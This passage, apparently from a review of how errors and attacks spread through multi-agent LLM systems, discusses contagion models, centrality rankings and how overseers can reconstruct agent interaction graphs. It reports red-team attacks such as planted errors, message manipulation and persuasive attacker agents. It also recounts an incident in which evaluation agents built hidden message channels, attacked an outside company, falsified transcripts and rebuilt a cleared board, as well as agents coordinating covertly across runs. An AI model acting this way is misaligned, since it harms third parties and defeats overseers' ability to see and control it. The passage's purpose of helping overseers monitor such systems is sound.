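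The runs without checks are more useful for estimating influence. The planted figure appeared in 96.8% of the researcher's outputs, 92.2% of the analyst's, 65.9% of the writer's and 60.7% of the final reports. That gives passing rates of 0.95, 0.71 and 0.92 for the three handoffs. Most of the loss came when the writer turned the analyst's numbers into prose, so an average rate for the whole chain would be wrong for every handoff. These rates also depend on matching numbers, which can't distinguish a writer that dropped the error from one that dropped the figure but kept the conclusion drawn from it.

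The same ambiguity affects the paper's main result. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents, a GPT-4o judge with no access to the filings flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the reviewer's. Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to see. That probably explains part of the drop, but a judge also cannot flag an error that an agent has already removed.

Stronger models notice more errors while the errors are still raw figures. Llama 3 70B flagged 51.4% of them at the first step, and Qwen3.5-397B flagged 87.0%. The models mainly missed wrong dollar amounts, because a cost figure that is 13% too high still looks plausible. Even a very sceptical agent cannot detect such an error if it cannot look up the true figure.

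Longer chains can also reduce errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten encyclopedia topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. The study split every answer into single claims and used reference facts and a language-model judge to score each claim between 0 (well supported) and 1 (unsupported). In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last.

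The two studies contradict each other less than it seems. In the financial chain, agents saw only their predecessor's text and could not look up a company's costs. In the encyclopedia chains, every agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, and the questions covered topics that any large model learns well in training. Singh and Pawar also followed individual planted errors, while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer. That average can improve when an agent adds safe claims, even if the original error is still there. Part of the score also depends on how closely a claim resembles a reference fact, and a claim that is wrong only in its date resembles the correct fact very closely. The falling score is therefore decent evidence that later agents cleaned up answers, but only weak evidence about how far any one error travelled.

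### Agents that will not budge

In the simplest contagion models every agent is equally easy to infect. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people in groups revise their opinions, gives each agent a degree of belief instead, and lets agents differ in how far they follow others. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, applied it to language-model agents. Let $b_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ gives to a false answer in round $t$. The next round's belief is

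$$b_i(t+1)=\gamma_i s_i+(1-\gamma_i)\alpha_i\,b_i(t)+(1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t).$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's starting belief, and $\gamma_i$ is its stubbornness, the weight it keeps on that belief throughout the discussion. A fraction $\alpha_i$ of the remaining weight goes to the agent's current belief, and the rest is divided among its neighbours by the weights $w_{ij}$, which add up to 1.

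Take lead A in the team of thirteen, which reads P and its own three workers and trusts all four equally. A and its workers begin by giving the false answer a probability of 0.1, while P is certain of it. The neighbours' average is $(1+3\times0.1)/4=0.325$. With $\gamma=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.5$, A's next belief is

$$0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.5\times0.1+0.8\times0.5\times0.325=0.02+0.04+0.13=0.19.$$

A's belief in the false answer has nearly doubled, but A still rates that answer as unlikely. The three workers kept the belief from rising further, whereas under the independent cascade model they would have made no difference.

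In the model, if one agent never changes its belief and the others have no lasting attachment to their starting beliefs ($\gamma=0$), they all end up sharing the stubborn agent's belief. This is because, once beliefs have settled, the agent that gives the false answer the lowest probability has a belief equal to the average of its neighbours' beliefs. None of those is lower than its own, so they must all be equal to it. The same holds for the neighbours' neighbours, and so on through the network to the stubborn agent. The stubborn agent's position affects how long the others take to adopt its belief, but not whether they do.

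If the other agents stay even slightly attached to their starting beliefs, an agent that never yields can't take over the group, and its position matters again. Abedini and colleagues derive formulas for how much of the group's final average belief comes from such an agent. In a team of six with $\gamma=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.5$ for everyone else, the formulas give a share of 0.72 at the hub of a star, 0.40 in a mesh, and 0.29 at the edge of a star.

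To test the model, Abedini and colleagues had teams of four to eight agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and report a probability for every option in each round. The agents never saw the equation. The model fitted the reported beliefs well, explaining from 85% of the variance for the small Ministral-3-14B to 98% at the upper end, where Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B were. When Abedini and colleagues fitted the model up to round 7 and predicted rounds 8 to 10, it explained 77% to 97% of the variance.

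The predictions are less impressive than they look. Beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round 7 might do nearly as well. The prompts also gave agents personalities modelled on the theory, such as being more or less willing to change their minds. The fits do establish that reported beliefs move roughly like weighted averages, which is quite different from catching an infection.

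The experiments with a single stubborn agent test the ranking directly. Abedini and colleagues gave one agent in each team of six a random wrong answer and told it to keep defending it. They used only questions that the team got right without this attacker. With the attacker at the hub of a star, an average of 65% of the honest agents switched from a right first answer to a wrong final one, compared with 33% in a mesh and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star. The theory predicts this order. Even at the hub, the attacker did not mislead all the honest agents on average, which is consistent with agents having some attachment to their first answer.

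The choice of language model mattered about as much as position. With honest agents of medium stubbornness, averaged over the three positions, the attacker succeeded 49% of the time against Ministral-3-14B, 19% against GPT-5 mini and 9% against GPT-OSS-120B. In a team that mixes models, an agent's influence could therefore depend heavily on which models read its messages.

### Correction in both directions

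The attack experiments measure only how often agents abandon a right answer. An overseer also needs to know how often agents recover from a wrong one, because an error that readers usually correct is not much of a threat wherever it starts. If 5% of the correct agents become wrong in every round and 20% of the wrong ones recover, then in the long run a fifth of the agents are wrong, regardless of where the error started.

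In the unchecked financial chain, Singh and Pawar count 26.6% of the planted errors as corrected, even though no agent after the researcher had the filings. Presumably the agents worked out the true values from other figures or remembered them from training. In the encyclopedia chains of Jamshidi and colleagues, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while the score for unsupported claims improved. The loss is small, but it suggests that the agents discarded or corrupted some correct claims while removing false ones.

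Which way opinions move seems to depend on whether agents can recognise the truth. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) simulated networks of 30 agents that rewrote short opinions after reading each other's. Two campaigning agents with equal budgets argued opposite sides of each of eight claims, which ranged from false to well supported, and a separate model rated the opinions afterwards. Opinions drifted even when nobody campaigned, and for some claims this drift made up a sizeable part of a campaign's apparent effect. After subtracting the drift, Nasim and Fay found that opinions tended to move towards the side the evidence favoured more than towards the side a campaigner was assigned. One likely reason is that campaigners did not always argue their assigned side when the evidence was against it.

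This is hard to explain with a fixed $\beta$ and $\delta$, because the same agents on the same lines would need one pair of values for a false claim and another for a true one. According to Nasim and Fay, other researchers have found that classical opinion models fit language-model agents much better with an added term for the position a language model tends towards by default.

The type of task may also matter. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* reports that, in experiments on five open models, late corrections made beliefs swing back and forth when agents held positions for or against something. The swings disappeared when agents answered factual questions with evidence at hand, because agents that reached the correct answer kept it.

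None of these experiments used the largest current models, though GPT-5.3 and GPT-5 mini are more recent than most models in this literature. Better models contain more factual knowledge, so they should correct more errors about general facts. There is less reason to expect them to correct more errors about the project itself, such as which file is current or what the client asked for, because training cannot supply that information.

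### What a wrong model does to the ranking

The independent cascade model suits agents that act on a single message, and the linear threshold model suits agents that weigh how many sources agree. If agents rework the material at each step, each handoff needs its own probability of passing on an error, which may differ between a raw number and a sentence based on it. The Friedkin–Johnsen model suits repeated discussion of a question that calls for judgement. When agents can look up the answer, the model needs to favour correct answers over wrong ones, and none of these three does so unless the overseer adds that feature.

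The table shows how much the choice matters in the team of thirteen. The last row is the sum of the agents' final beliefs in the error when the seed never gives up the error and the other agents start with no belief in it.

| Assumption | P | A lead | A worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cascade, 0.5 on every line | 4.75 | 4.25 | 2.88 |
| The same, but messages up the hierarchy succeed with 0.05 | 4.75 | 2.68 | 1.11 |
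| The same as the first row, but leads adopt with only 0.1 | 1.75 | 3.25 | 1.28 |
| Linear threshold, equal weights | 4.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, $\gamma=0.2$, $\alpha=0.5$, equal weights | 3.25 | 3.63 | 1.67 |

Choosing the wrong spread model makes fairly little difference here. An overseer who watches P because of the independent cascade model is still watching an agent with 80% of the best agent's influence if the linear threshold model is correct, and 90% if the Friedkin–Johnsen model is. A wrong guess about who believes whom matters far more. P has only 54% of a lead's influence if leads are sceptical, and a lead has only 56% of P's if superiors ignore what their subordinates send them.

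The gap between hub and worker in LangGraph suggests that such one-sided trust is common in systems with a supervisor. An overseer of this team would therefore do well to use the first few probes to test whether the leads accept a false claim from P, and whether P accepts one from them, before running enough cascades to distinguish between the equations.

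## How does the shape of the interaction graph decide who is influential?

An error can travel only between connected agents, so the shape of the interaction graph limits how far it can spread. How readily agents believe each other determines how close it comes to that limit. Most multi-agent systems are chains, stars, trees, meshes or mixtures of these. In a chain or a star, the most influential agent is easy to identify. In a tree, it depends on how often agents pass errors on, and in a mesh, the graph alone doesn't identify one.

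### Chain, star, tree and mesh

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the one before it, so an agent's errors can reach only the agents after it. The first agent therefore has the widest reach, but going first matters little if agents often drop errors. If each handoff passes an error on with probability 0.5, the first agent's influence, meaning the expected number of agents that hold its error, itself included, is $1+0.5+0.25+\dots$, which stays below 2 however long the chain is. In a chain of thirteen, the first agent's influence is 2.00 and the seventh agent's is 1.98. At 0.92 per handoff, the rate that Xie and colleagues fitted to their chain of five, influence falls from 4.3 for the first agent to 1 for the last.

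In a star graph, the hub is the most influential agent because it is one handoff away from every other agent, while an outer agent's error has to pass through the hub to reach the others. The hub can therefore stop an outer agent's error from spreading by rejecting it.

A tree is a star whose outer agents are also hubs. The agent at the top is close to all the others, but the agents in the middle may have more neighbours.

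In a mesh, every agent reads every other agent's output, so all positions are equal. Any difference in influence has to come from something else, such as the agents' roles, their language models or the order in which they speak.

The table compares the shapes with thirteen agents each. Lines run both ways in every shape except the chain. In the independent cascade column, an error has a 0.5 chance of spreading along each line. In the linear threshold column, each agent weights its sources equally.

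| Shape | Starting agent | Independent cascade | Linear threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | First | 2.00 | 13 |
| | Last | 1.00 | 1 |
| Star | Hub | 7.00 | 13 |
| | Outer agent | 4.25 | 2 |
| Tree (the example team) | P | 4.75 | 4 |
| | A lead | 4.25 | 5 |
| | A worker | 2.88 | 2 |
| Mesh | Any agent | 12.99 | 5.04 |

The most influential agent is the same under both models in the chain and the star, and differs only in the tree. The models differ far more in how much an error spreads, especially in the mesh. Under independent cascade, an error in the mesh has so many routes that it reaches nearly every agent, whereas under linear threshold each source has only a twelfth of the total influence on the agent reading it. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) summarises earlier work on graph shapes as favouring moderately sparse communication, which limits the spread of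 errors but still lets useful information through.

### Injecting an error at the hub and at a leaf

Xie and colleagues tested the effect of position directly in two star-shaped teams of four agents, one built with CrewAI and one with LangGraph. Each team had a coordinator at the hub and three workers at the leaves, with roles such as developer and reviewer. The researchers put a false notice in the standing instructions of either the hub or a leaf and measured the infection rate.

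| Framework | Error starts at the hub | Error starts at a leaf | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.29 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.31 |

The leaf rates are surprisingly low. The leaf alone makes up 25% of a team of four, so if the 9.7% rate counts the seed, no agent adopted the notice in at least 61% of the LangGraph runs, not even the worker whose instructions contained it. This is possible because LangGraph's supervisor may never call that worker.

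An error at the hub always reached every worker, so a worker's error should reach everyone if the hub adopts it and no one otherwise. If the leaf rate excludes the seed, it is therefore the chance that the hub adopts a worker's error, which is about 10% in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI.

The graph explains only part of the gap between errors that start at the hub and errors that start at a worker, although Xie and colleagues conclude that the hub's vulnerability is an intrinsic property of the topology. If every link carried errors equally well in both directions, a hub that always infected its workers would also always be infected by them, and the two starting points would give the same result. If the hub weighed its three workers equally, as in the linear threshold model, it would adopt a worker's error a third of the time. The measured rates are well below a third, which suggests one-sided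 trust or hubs that ignore some workers.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that an overseer should watch the hub of a supervised team, but it doesn't show that every star would produce a six- to tenfold gap. Xie and colleagues also don't report how many runs this comparison used. In addition, an error in an agent's standing instructions is harder to correct than one it makes while working.

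### Three ways to score a position

An overseer who knows which agents interact but not how easily errors pass between them can still score each agent by its position in the graph. These scores are called centrality measures, and three are useful here.

An agent's degree is the number of neighbours it has. In a graph with one-way arrows, the relevant count is the number of agents that read the agent's output. Degree measures how many agents an error can reach in one step, so it indicates influence best when errors rarely spread past the first step.

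An agent's reachability is the number of agents, including itself, that an error starting there would reach if every handoff passed it on. An agent's influence cannot exceed its reachability, and the two are equal only when agents are repeatedly exposed to the error and never recover.

Eigenvector centrality also takes into account how well connected an agent's neighbours are. Each agent's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores. In the team of thirteen, let $x$ be the score of P, $y$ that of a lead and $z$ that of a worker. The scores must satisfy

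$$\rho x=3y,\qquad \rho y=x+3z,\qquad \rho z=y .$$

Only the ratios between scores matter, so set $y=1$. Then $x=3/\rho$ and $z=1/\rho$, and the middle equation becomes $\rho=6/\rho$. The spectral radius is therefore $\sqrt6$ again, and the scores are 1.22 for P, 1 for a lead and 0.41 for a worker. P scores higher than a lead despite having fewer neighbours because all of P's neighbours are leads, while most of a lead's neighbours are workers.

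| Agent | Degree | Reachability | Eigenvector score | Influence at 0.5 per line | Influence at 0.1 per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 13 | 1.22 | 4.75 | 1.39 |
| A lead | 4 | 13 | 1.00 | 4.25 | 1.43 |
| A worker | 1 | 13 | 0.41 | 2.88 | 1.13 |

At 0.5 per line, the eigenvector puts the agents in the right order and degree does not. At 0.1 it is the other way round. If $p$ is the chance that an error crosses a line, the difference in influence between P and a lead is

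$$\Gamma(\text{P})-\Gamma(\text{A})=p\,(1-p)\,(6p-1),$$

so P is more influential only when $p$ is above one sixth. Below that, most errors die after one step, and a lead has more neighbours to infect in that step. Reachability cannot separate the agents at all, because with two-way lines everyone can reach everyone.

In the linear threshold model, an agent's influence in any tree with two-way lines and equal weights is exactly one more than its degree. For example, a lead that hears the error from P adopts it with probability 1/4, and its three workers then follow, so the lead and its workers add $\tfrac14\times(1+3)=1$ adopter on average. The same calculation holds at every level, so each neighbour of the seed, together with the agents reached through it, adds exactly one adopter on average.

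### Where the eigenvector rule breaks down

Xie and colleagues take the most dangerous starting point to be the agent with the largest entry in the graph's principal eigenvector, and they recommend finding it that way. This rule follows from their growth equation. If an error keeps spreading for many rounds while few agents hold it, one pattern of growth dominates, and the eigenvector describes that pattern. The rule correctly picks the hub of a star with two-way lines, but in two kinds of graph it can pick the wrong agent.

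An error can reach several agents even in a graph without loops, where the growth condition predicts that errors cannot grow. Suppose that in the team of thirteen, P writes to the leads, the leads write to the workers, and the workers write to no one. One message from P becomes three, then nine, and then none. With no loop to keep messages going, the long-run growth factor and the spectral radius are both zero. An error that starts at P still reaches 4.75 agents on average, the same as when messages go both ways.

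The eigenvector does even worse. With $\rho=0$, every agent that another agent reads must score zero. That includes P and the leads, while the workers can have any scores. An overseer who followed the rule would watch a worker, whose errors reach no other agent in this team.

The same problem affects the paper's own codeword experiments. The one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero, and with its fitted recovery rate the predicted growth factor is 0.995 per round, so a small error should slowly die out, but 92% of the agents ended up infected. Another version of the chain added a return line between each pair of neighbours with probability 0.3. It had a 76% chance of getting at least one return line, which is enough to raise the spectral radius from 0 to 1, yet final infection was lower, at 82%. LangChain and MetaGPT, two of the six frameworks in the paper, also pass work only forwards,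 so the growth condition is uninformative for them too.

For graphs without loops, a better measure adds up the routes that leave an agent, giving a route of $k$ steps the weight $p^k$. Network researchers call this sum Katz centrality. In the top-down team, it gives exactly 4.75 for P, 2.5 for a lead and 1 for a worker. It overestimates influence when several routes lead to the same agent, because that agent can adopt the error only once.

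**Graphs with one-way arrows and loops.** Every graph has two sets of eigenvector scores, which are the same when all lines are two-way but can otherwise differ greatly. In the table of connections $A$, each row shows whom one agent reads. The right eigenvector $\mathbf r$ therefore gives a high score to agents that read high-scoring agents, and the left eigenvector $\boldsymbol\ell$ gives one to agents that high-scoring agents read. If an error starts at agent $v$ and stays rare, the agents' probabilities of holding it after many rounds are approximately

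$$\mathbf s(t)\approx\lambda^t\,\frac{\ell_v}{\sum_i \ell_i r_i}\,\mathbf r,\qquad \lambda=(1-\delta)+\beta\rho(A).$$

The seed appears in this formula only through $\ell_v$, so the left eigenvector ranks the seeds. The right eigenvector shows which agents the error affects. Xie and colleagues say that the error grows along the principal eigenvector without specifying left or right, but this is the right eigenvector.

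Suppose the original team of thirteen gains a writer that reads everyone and that no one reads. Its score in the right eigenvector is 3.22, more than two and a half times P's, so it would rank as the most dangerous seed under the rule. But its influence is exactly 1, and its score in the left eigenvector is zero.

Suppose the writer is replaced by a search agent that reads no one and whose notes all thirteen others read. Its right score is zero and its left score is 3.22. If each line passes on an error with probability 0.5, an error in its notes reaches at least 7.5 agents on average, far more than an error from P. Search agents and report writers are common in real systems, so an overseer who uses the wrong eigenvector could easily miss the agent whose errors spread furthest.

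Even the left eigenvector describes only how a rare error grows over many rounds. In a team of thirteen, a growing error does not stay rare for long, and the eigenvector does not account for how low $p$ is. When the graph is known, simulating cascades with a few plausible values of $p$ avoids both problems and takes little more effort.

### Which structures withstand a faulty agent?

Comparisons of whole structures seem at first to contradict the finding that hubs are dangerous. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent at a time faulty in six existing systems, either by rewriting its instructions to make it produce subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. The systems used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for code, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical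 systems, 10.5% in flat ones, where agents talk to each other as equals, and 23.7% in linear ones.

However, the faulty agents in the hierarchical systems were a debater and a solver, both working under a judge or evaluator that could compare several answers to the same question. The result therefore shows that a hierarchy copes well with errors from below, which fits the low leaf rates of Xie and colleagues, but it doesn't show how a hierarchy handles an error at the top. In the linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code, so its mistakes went straight into the product.

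The protection also depends on overlap between the agents' work. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* points out that the agents in a tree usually work on different subtasks, so the agent above them has no second answer to compare. In the team of thirteen, P could catch a wrong figure from A if B had looked up the same figure, but not if only A had.

Huang and colleagues tested only two systems per structure, and these differed in much more than shape. The study also measured task scores rather than adoption of the planted errors, and the two can move in opposite directions. In some settings the planted errors raised the score, because an obvious mistake led another agent to demand a correction that also fixed an older mistake.

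*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest figures for the effect of structure. It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations of models and tasks. Teams of independent agents reportedly amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times.

The amplification factor of Kim and colleagues measures extra work caused by coordination failures, which they estimated from the text in the agents' logs. The factor of 17 for independent teams therefore does not mean that those teams made 17 times as many mistakes. The ratio of team to single-agent failure rates was only about 1.1 to 1.3, and it could not have reached 2 because single agents already failed 53% of the tasks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives another limit. If independent agents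 each do one subtask and any wrong subtask spoils the result, a team of $n$ fails at most $n$ times as often as one agent, and the largest teams of Kim and colleagues had nine. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for efficiency and other measures of coordination, the amplification factor had no significant relation to performance ($p=0.658$).

The factor also does not measure an agent's influence. The independent agents exchanged no messages, so none could adopt another's error, and the study did not test how much influence individual agents had in the other teams.

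Its breakdown of error types is more useful. Agents contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases in centralised teams and 16.8% in independent ones. They left out needed information in 8.3% of cases in centralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones. These results support the view that a coordinator can filter out its workers' errors, but again do not show what happens when the coordinator is wrong.

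### Reaching many agents or reaching the answer

Influence is measured by how many agents adopt an error, but an overseer may care more about whether the error gets into the final product. In a one-way chain, these two criteria rank the agents in opposite orders. The first agent's errors can reach the most agents, although they may disappear at any handoff. The last agent's errors always end up in the product because no agent comes after it, even though they reach no other agent.

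In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) manipulated the messages that one agent received to try to make a team give a particular wrong answer to biology questions. The team was a tree of two parents with two children each. Each pair of children discussed the question and reported to their parent, and the two parents then settled the answer. With the AutoGen framework, the attack succeeded 40.7% of the time through a child and 67.4% through a parent. Nothing travels back down this tree, so an error from a child can reach four agents, counting the child itself, while one from a parent can reach only two. The parents may have mattered more because they decided the answer.

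With the Camel framework, the rates were 68.2% and 96.5%, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which Camel results belong to the tree. On programming tasks, where the attack tried to slip an extra function into the code, position made almost no difference, with about 97% of attempts succeeding from either place.

Speaking order had a similar effect in a mesh of three agents. In AutoGen, the attack on the biology questions succeeded 43.9% of the time through the second speaker and 95.3% through the third. The two agents have the same position in the graph, but no agent spoke after the third to object before a judge read the discussion and decided. Similarly, the damage predicted by Yu and colleagues' mathematical model depends on where the error occurs and which output is examined, as well as on the graph.

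However, being last is not always more dangerous. Huang and colleagues measured how many programming problems a team still solved when either an agent that hands out tasks or an agent that carries them out was faulty. In MetaGPT, a one-way pipeline, the team solved 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty coder. In Camel, it solved 25.3% when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3% when the agent following them was. Both gaps are a reason to watch the agent that hands out the work, but each is only seven or eight of the 164 problems and could easily be chance.

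Attacks on MetaGPT by He and colleagues also succeeded more often through earlier agents. On the same set of problems, the success rate was between 90% and 98% through the three roles before the engineer and 75.7% through the engineer. An early error about what to build can affect all the work that follows, and later agents have no reason to question it if it looks like part of the assignment. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which disrupted messages in 100 tasks, also found large differences between stages. The harm from a lost message depended on what it contained and whether later agents could get the information elsewhere.

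A high rank in the team does not guarantee influence, so an overseer who uses the organisation chart as the interaction graph may watch the wrong agents. ChatDev, a system modelled on a software company, has agents with titles such as chief executive and programmer. Attacks by He and colleagues never succeeded through the chief executive or the chief product officer, but on the same programming problems they succeeded 52.7% of the time through the chief technology officer and 60.1% through the programmer. Only the chief technology officer and the programmer take part in the coding phase, and each phase has its own fixed goal and output.

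## How much of the interaction graph can an overseer see?

An overseer who runs all the agents can reconstruct the interaction graph, which shows who reads whom, if the software saves the input it assembles for each agent before calling the language model. The overseer can see much less of the graph when other firms run some of the agents, when agents choose their own contacts, or when messages travel through channels that nobody designed for messages.

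### Building the graph from logs

To draw the graph, the overseer goes through every call to a language model, lists the pieces of text in the input, and draws an arrow from each agent whose earlier output supplied one of them. The overseer then counts the runs in which each arrow appears to see how often that link is active.

Saved inputs are a better record than a list of delivered messages, because a message may have dropped out of an agent's context by the time the agent writes. Two kinds of link are still easy to miss. If a program condenses three agents' messages into one paragraph, the graph needs an arrow from each of the three to any agent that reads the paragraph, even if none of their wording survives. And when an agent opens a file that another agent wrote, the log may list the source as a file tool instead of the agent that wrote it, so the overseer has to record writes as well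 as reads.

The diagram a developer drew when designing the system is a weaker guide. Such diagrams tend to show who delegates to whom and leave out the replies, which can carry errors too. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) count both delegation and feedback as routes for contamination. A diagram also shows optional steps as if they happened every time. Some frameworks have no fixed diagram because they design a new graph for each task. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested three of these in *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection*. In one, the average team for general-knowledge questions had 5.42 agents and 7.84 links, so the number of agents varied between questions.

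How often a link is active can matter as much as whether it exists. Suppose that in the team of thirteen, P and lead C exchange messages in only one run out of five. On average, an error crosses their link with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5. P's influence falls from 4.75 to 3.75 and lead A's from 4.25 to 3.75, so the two tie, although the diagram looks the same. Ruling out a link also takes many runs. A link that appears in none of 20 logged runs could still be active in up to 14% of runs, at 95% confidence.

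### What one missing link does to the ranking

Now suppose that the line between P and C is as active as any other, but the overseer's map leaves it out.

| Agent | Influence in the real graph | Influence according to the map |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4.75 | 3.50 |
| Lead A or B | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Lead C | 4.25 | 2.50 |
| A worker under A or B | 2.88 | 2.56 |
| A worker under C | 2.88 | 2.00 |

The map ranks A and B first instead of P. This mistake does little harm, since A is nearly as influential as P. An overseer who can watch two agents loses nothing, because the best pair on the map is C with either A or B, and any two leads are a best pair in the real graph. The map does most harm if the overseer uses it to rule agents out, because it ranks C below the workers under A and B, even though C is as influential as the other leads.

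Conversely, an unintended link that is missing from the map can make an agent look safer than it is. If B1 regularly opens a file that A1 writes, A1's influence rises from 2.88 to 4.05, just below lead B's. On a map without this link, A1 looks like any other worker.

### Agents that belong to different people

When several firms run the agents, each firm's log covers only its own agents. Suppose another firm runs a second team of thirteen agents with the same structure, and A1 also exchanges messages with that team's planner. If adopters in both teams are counted, A1's influence rises to 5.25, P's to 5.34 and A's to 5.44. A overtakes P because it is closer to the link between the teams. If the first firm counts only its own agents, P stays first and the firm has no reason to look at A1, since the extra damage falls on its partner. The effect of a missing link therefore depends mostly on how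 many agents lie beyond it.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a network in which many links form only at run time. More than 100 agents, each acting for a person, ran continuously on an internal platform with a forum, direct messages and a marketplace. The testers sent one agent a malicious message that asked for private data and for help spreading the message. It reached all six agents in the test group, returned to the first, and circulated for over twelve minutes until the agents hit limits on how much they could do. Each agent chose the next recipient, so a map drawn in advance could not have contained the path. The test group was too small to show how far such a message would travel across the full network.

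In another test, the testers used one agent to get personal data out of a second. The first agent wrote its own, friendlier version of the request, which left no trace of the original sender. An overseer who looked for copied text would miss the link. Saved inputs would reveal it, but only to someone with both agents' logs, which the platform's owner could hold but the agents' users could not. Microsoft Research notes that the pattern can be seen only by tracing messages across the network.

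Counting messages can also point to the wrong agent. When the testers had one agent post a false accusation against another, the thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and the agent that made the post wrote 108 of the comments. A message count would rank that agent first, but the claim came from an attacker who never posted. In another test, three accounts controlled by the attacker vouched for each other, and many agents took their agreement as confirmation. An interaction graph that showed these accounts as independent sources would be wrong, and a linear threshold model based on it would count the attacker three times.

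### Shared memory

A shared notebook removes most of the structure that a ranking depends on. If all thirteen agents read and write the same notebook, every agent has an arrow to every other, and the tree becomes a mesh in which all positions are equal. Logs of individual reads can restore some of the differences, because agents rarely open every entry. The overseer can also draw the notebook as a separate node, at the hub of a star. Checking new entries then covers every error that spreads through the notebook. This is one of the few cases where more connections make the overseer's job easier, but it works only if the overseer knows that the notebook exists.

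### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The intended interaction graph had no arrows, so every agent should have had an influence of exactly 1. Instead, some agents found they could leave each other messages in shared internal infrastructure, and hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

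Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the agents' messages and transcripts. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 were taking part in the attack, the vast majority of those active on the board at the time.

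Two agents stand out. One founded the main board when it asked for help with a task that turned out to be impossible. The other arrived about ten hours later with the same task, became the founder's designated successor, and handed out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agent runs they randomly sampled, 9 had at some point received work that led back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

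The evidence doesn't show that an overseer could have stopped the whole thing by watching these two agents. Other agents had set up a different board about five hours before the main one, so the founder was replaceable. Many agents were already working on the projects that the coordinator then organised. Tracing an assignment back to the coordinator shows a path in the interaction graph, but the coordinator's influence also depends on what the recipient would have done without the assignment.

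The same problem arises with the agents' most consequential mistake, the belief that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Most activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack went into projects based on this belief, and the attack seems to have aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked. This may have been a huge error cascade, but it is unclear how many agents adopted the belief from another agent. The board's founder passed it on to the later coordinator, and agents could also arrive at it by reading the benchmark's published paper.

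Anderson adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 agents that found it were therefore more receptive than those that never did, and a passing rate estimated from their behaviour would be too high for the rest.

Even afterwards, recovering the graph took the investigators six days on OpenAI's premises and roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data missed a small part of the communication, some of which ran through other boards. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, and logs that agents can alter are a poor basis for mapping their interactions.

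An operator can also close a channel without noticing it. According to Anderson, OpenAI cleared the original board without detecting it, and the agents later set it up again. OpenAI had switched off monitoring for these evaluations, so the incident doesn't show what normal monitoring would have caught. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that its production safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Other unplanned channels lie outside the operator's systems. Anderson also describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories.

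### Reconstructing a hidden graph from outside

An overseer without logs can try to infer the links between agents from the system's outputs. Studies of this come from security research, where the observer is an attacker, but an auditor without the operator's help would have the same view.

Most of them score the result with F1, which combines the share of reconstructed links that are real (precision) with the share of real links found (recall). If a reconstruction has as many links as the real graph, F1 is the fraction of its links that are real.

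Liang and colleagues assumed the least access. Like any user, they could send the system requests and see its final answers, but they knew nothing about its agents. Across three frameworks and five graph shapes, all with GPT-4o, the average F1 was 0.944 for agents and 0.939 for links. One-way chains were easiest, at 0.98 or above for links. Trees scored between 0.89 and 0.91, and stars scored about the same.

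On a tree with twelve lines, such as the team of thirteen, a score of 0.9 means slightly more than one wrong line. That is very good for a method with so little access, but one missing line was enough to put A ahead of P. In a star, the same error rate would rarely hide the hub, because the remaining lines would still meet there.

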